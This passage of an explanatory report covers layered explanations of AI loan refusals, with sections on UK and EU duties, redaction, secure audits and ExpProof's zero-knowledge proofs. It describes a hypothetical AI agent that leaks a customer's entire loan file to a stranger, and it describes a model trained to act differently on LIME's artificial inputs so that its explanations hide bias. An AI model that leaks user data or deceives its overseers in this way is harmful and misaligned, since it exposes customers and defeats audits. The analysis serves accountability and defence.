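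In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which contained a planted error. The error detection rate was 73.5% with ordinary text and 80.6% to 85.6% with three interactive formats, such as a diagram of the steps, which also let participants work faster. All the formats presented the same reasoning, so a bank may be able to help its reviewers catch more errors without disclosing more.

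Adding detail can also make readers less critical. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. A longer letter might therefore persuade a refused applicant without helping them judge the decision.

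Many readers never reach the deeper layers. Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that flags manipulation by chatbots, wanted detail on demand but used it less when it took more effort to reach. Some participants in *Better Together?* (2024) found the information that mattered most to them in the third and deepest level. A lender should therefore put whatever an applicant needs to contest the decision in the first layer.

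### British guidance on layered explanations

In *Task 6*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends that organisations explain AI decisions in layers, with the most relevant explanation first and the rest in a second or third layer, for instance behind tabs or links, so that they don't overload people. The ICO also says organisations should let people discuss the decision with a competent human. Organisations can give some information before the decision, such as who is responsible for it and what data the system uses, but they usually have to give the reasons for the individual result afterwards.

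This advice comes from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO has also drafted guidance on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. According to its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must respond to a challenge within a month, or three months if the case is complex.

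The draft also describes something close to two tiers of detail. The applicant gets a concise explanation, while the person who reviews a challenged decision should get all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. The ICO recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points, which the reviewer can compare with the explanation.

The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions was not yet final in late 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described it as "forthcoming". A new body had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

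### A refused loan

Allana and colleagues note that developers use explanations to find errors, affected people to understand a decision, and regulators to check compliance. The table shows how a bank could divide the information about a refused loan.

| Recipient | What they see | When | Under what duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Main reasons, a change that would have led to approval, and how to challenge the decision | With the refusal or on request | GDPR in the EU; Regulation B in the US, which requires only the reasons |
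| Debt adviser | The applicant's copy and several ways to qualify | When the applicant authorises it | No separate duty; the adviser relies on the applicant's rights |
| Auditor | The model, test results and records without names | Before launch and after major changes | Usually a contract with confidentiality terms |
| Regulator | The rule, the logs and individual files | During an inspection or complaint | Legal powers to demand information |
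| Court | The disputed material and both sides' arguments | If the applicant sues | The court's own powers |

The hardest decision is how much detail to give advisers. Seeing several ways to qualify helps a single client, but an adviser with hundreds of clients could collect enough of these counterfactuals to copy the model. The bank could verify advisers' identities and set query limits that match their caseloads, but it would still have to trust them.

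### An AI agent's harmful action

Suppose the bank also offers an AI agent, built on another company's model, that can send documents for customers. A customer asks it to send a payslip to a landlord, and it sends the entire loan file to a stranger. An explanation of this mistake has to cover each step, including which files the agent opened and whether anyone approved the message.

The next table applies if the bank is the controller under the GDPR and the model's provider is its *processor*, which handles the data on the bank's behalf.

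| Recipient | What they see | When | Under what duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the customer) | What happened, the likely consequences and the bank's response | Without undue delay, if the risk to the customer is high | GDPR Article 34 |
| Business customer (the bank) | The provider's log of the agent's actions and its account of the failure | Without undue delay after the provider learns of the breach | GDPR Article 33 |
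| Outside evaluator | The relevant traces and a version of the task with invented data | After the bank has contained the leak | None under the GDPR; usually a contract |
| Investigator from the data protection authority | The original logs, traces and files | A first report normally within 72 hours, and the rest on demand | GDPR Articles 33 and 58 |

It isn't always clear which company is the controller. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the British regulator asked companies about six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the controller. If the bank and the provider disagree on this, the customer may not know who owes the explanation. These GDPR duties cover only personal data. If the agent had deleted a business's price list instead, the business would depend mainly on its contract.

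The bank may also lack the evidence to explain the mistake, because large providers withhold raw reasoning traces. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, proposes tiered access. Companies that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. This would help the bank, but there is no tier for the customer whose file went to a stranger. Providers would also need to verify their business customers carefully, since a competitor could pose as one to collect traces.

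### Redaction by rule and by model

Before the bank gives a file to an auditor, it has to remove details the auditor doesn't need. Software that looks for fixed patterns is predictable, but it would miss a sentence like "she stopped working after her diagnosis". A language model can recognise such a sentence, but it may miss a detail in one document that it caught in another.

Language models have performed poorly at redacting their own reasoning. In the tests of personal assistants, they rarely replaced personal details with placeholders, even when told to. Dedicated redaction software may do much better, but a low error rate per detail can still leave many files exposed. If a tool catches 99% of sensitive details, each file contains 20, and the misses are independent, nearly one file in five (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%) would still contain a sensitive detail.

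Redaction also fails if the tool can't read part of the file, so the bank would have to delete any encrypted reasoning blocks entirely.

Someone may also work out a missing detail from what remains. Suppose a report gives the average score as 60, the applicant's score as 10 and the Shapley value of income as −30, and the bank blacks out the value for debt, the only other factor. The two values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, which is −50, so the missing one is −20. Similarly, removing a name doesn't hide the identity of the only 47-year-old vet in a small town if the age, job and town are still in the text. So the bank has to check what the remaining text reveals as a whole.

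### Marking and challenging what is missing

If a bank deletes a passage from an explanation without marking the gap, the reader will think the explanation is complete. Marking the gap with a reason, such as "another person's data" or "trade secret", shows the reader where text was removed and which justification to challenge.

The mark can leak information too. "Removed: mental-health diagnosis" reveals that there is such a diagnosis. Even a broader label such as "health data" reveals something if it appears only in the files of people who are ill. The bank can use a few general labels in the applicant's copy and keep the exact reason in a record for reviewers.

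Marking a removal is useful only if the reader can challenge it. The letter should name a reviewer who did not make the removal and give a deadline for the review. A journalist who challenged redactions by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lost, but the department disclosed more material during the hearing.

If an authority or a court reviews a claimed trade secret in private, the applicant can't point out errors in a document they haven't seen. In some British national security cases, a *special advocate* sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party, but normally can't discuss it with them afterwards. Such an advocate would be too expensive for most loan disputes. A cheaper option is to let the applicant submit questions and corrections that the reviewer must check against the file.

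### Secure rooms and secure hardware

An auditor who needs to see the model itself can work in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. The bank checks any notes before they leave the room. This prevents the auditor from copying files, but a few exact counterfactuals in the notes could still reveal a linear model, so the bank has to restrict results as well as files. It should not be able to block a finding just because it is unfavourable, so an independent person should settle disputes over what can leave.

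Special hardware can reduce how much the bank and the auditor have to show each other. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that keeps data and code hidden from the computer's owner. The bank loads its model and the auditor loads a set of test applications. The processor runs the test, releases only the agreed results and signs a statement identifying the software it ran. The auditor never sees the model, and the bank can't prepare the model for those tests. But both have to trust the manufacturer, and such hardware can have side channels of its own.

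### Keeping explanation reports

A bank needs to keep a record of its explanations in case an applicant contests one. But Oksuz and colleagues treat stored explanation reports as sensitive data, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct the applications from them.

The law both limits how long records can be kept and requires some to be kept for a minimum period. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications and the statements of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, though this duty, like most others for such systems, has been delayed.

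The bank could reduce the risk by storing the application, the version of the model and any random numbers the explanation used, then recreating the full report only when somebody needs it. The stored application is still sensitive, but the bank has one copy to protect instead of several. It should also set a deletion date for each tier, since an auditor rarely needs a file for as long as a court might.

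An access log records who opened a report, when and why. It can show that an employee opened 500 reports in an afternoon, but it can't prevent a first misuse. The log should identify reports by number, because copying their contents into it would create another sensitive file.

### How a bank could give a flattering explanation

Under tiered disclosure, the applicant has to trust an explanation without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) points out that a bank has reason to abuse this trust, because an applicant could use an honest explanation to prove discrimination in court. The bank could refuse people with one model and explain the refusals with another. It could also use a different model for certain applicants, or replace the model after an audit.

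A bank can mislead people even when it explains the right model, by choosing convenient settings for the explanation method. Suppose the bank refuses everyone from one postcode. If every artificial application that LIME creates near the real one has that postcode, LIME can't detect the postcode's effect, and the explanation will show another factor, such as debt, instead.

Applicants could look for contradictions by comparing many explanations, but each applicant usually has only one. Few will find a contradiction as plain as the one in the Austrian phone case.

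### Proving that the explanation came from the model

ExpProof lets a bank prove that it calculated a LIME explanation correctly from a particular model, without revealing the model's weights. It uses two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* is a short string calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing anything else about the data.

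The process has four steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights before it receives any applications. The type and size of the model are public. The bank also fixes the settings for LIME, either publicly or with a commitment, and commits to a secret random number.
2. The applicant's software submits the application with a random number of its own. The two numbers together determine which artificial applications LIME will use, so neither side can choose a convenient sample.
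3. The bank calculates the decision and the explanation.
4. The bank sends both with a proof, which the applicant's software checks against the published commitment.

The explanation in the third step consists of the largest weights w that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁.

Here zᵢ is an artificial application, f(zᵢ) is the model's output for it, and πᵢ gives more importance to applications close to the real one. The last term, the sum of the sizes of the weights, pushes unimportant weights to zero.

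Finding this minimum inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the bank proves only that its answer is close enough. The proof does this by checking two numbers, which is much easier than repeating the search. One is the total that the bank's weights give. The other comes from a second problem, called the *dual*, whose values never exceed the true minimum. If the total is 10.02 and the dual value is 10.00, the true minimum must be between them, so the bank's answer is within 0.02 of it.

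Yadav and colleagues tested the method on three datasets about income and credit, using 300 artificial applications for each explanation. They used a server with 64 processors but didn't explicitly divide the work among them. They also tested BorderLIME, which searches for a nearby application with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. This helps applicants far from the decision boundary, because the artificial applications near them might all get the same result. The table shows average results for small neural networks.

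| | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |

One such server could produce about 1,200 proofs a day, at 1.17 minutes each. That rate is practical for a bank that sends one letter per refusal. Applicants could check a proof almost instantly, though most would need an app or an adviser to do it.

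The models in these tests were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights for the proof software reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point. The results don't show that a bank could prove explanations from a large language model at a reasonable cost.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show that the model is fair. A bank could commit to a model that refuses everyone from one postcode, and every explanation would pass the check. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could also train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations. It might use the postcode for realistic applications and ignore it for the artificial ones that LIME creates. Ruling this out would require a proof of how the bank trained the model, which other researchers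 are working on.

The proof doesn't show that the explanation is useful either. LIME only approximates the model near one application, and a correct calculation can still give a poor approximation. The explanation can also name features the applicant can't change. The proof also doesn't establish that the applicant's data were accurate or that a loan officer followed the model's decision.

Adding a proof to an explanation doesn't reduce what the explanation leaks. Yadav and colleagues prove that their method reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decision and explanation already reveal. For example, an explanation that reveals the weights of a linear model still reveals them when it comes with a proof.

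The proof is more useful when combined with an audit. An auditor can test the model for bias in a secure room and confirm that it matches the published commitment. Applicants can then check, without seeing the model, that it made their decisions and produced their explanations. This prevents the bank from swapping the model after the audit, as long as everyone receives the same commitment. If the bank retrains the model, it has to publish a new commitment and the auditor has to test the model again.

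### Where tiered disclosure can fail

Recipients can combine their versions of an explanation to learn more than either knew alone. For example, the applicant with an income of 32 (in thousands) could have had a debt of up to 11.5. In the applicant's letter, the bank rounds this limit down to a multiple of 5 and reports 10, so the true limit is at least 10 and below 15. If the bank rounds down to a multiple of 3 in an adviser's version, it reports 9, which means the limit is at least 9 and below 12. Together, the applicant and the adviser know that the limit is at least 10 and below 12.

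The bank can avoid this by making each coarser version from the next finer one. If the adviser's version rounds down to a multiple of 2.5, it reports 10, meaning at least 10 and below 12.5. Rounding that figure to a multiple of 5 gives the applicant's version, which adds nothing to what the adviser knows. The bank can do the same with noise by adding more to the adviser's version instead of starting again from the exact value. With either method, many applicants could still pool letters about different applications.

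An auditor could leak or sell the model. Logs and contracts may deter this, and small differences between copies can identify who leaked one, but none of these measures can retrieve a leaked copy. It is safer to divide the work so that one auditor tests the model with invented applications and another examines real files without seeing the model. But splitting the audit makes some problems harder to notice, such as a model that treats real applications differently from invented ones.

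A tiered system also depends on who is chosen to inspect the details. An auditor whom the bank selects and pays may avoid findings that would lose it the next contract. A regulator could instead appoint auditors and make them publish what they tested and what they could not see. Outsiders should still be free to investigate, since outsiders showed that people could read large providers' encrypted reasoning.

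The public gets the least detail, although it has an interest in patterns that no single refusal letter can show. The Dutch court objected to the SyRI fraud system partly because of its secrecy from the public, and giving a few auditors private access would not fully answer that objection. A bank can publish refusal and error rates for different groups, and how often human reviewers overturned the model's decisions, while revealing little about any one applicant. The ICO already wants organisations to monitor the results of such reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a faulty system.

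A bank has the least reason to publish these figures voluntarily when they look bad, so publication would have to be compulsory. The method of calculation would also have to be standard, or the bank could choose the groups and periods that made it look fairest.
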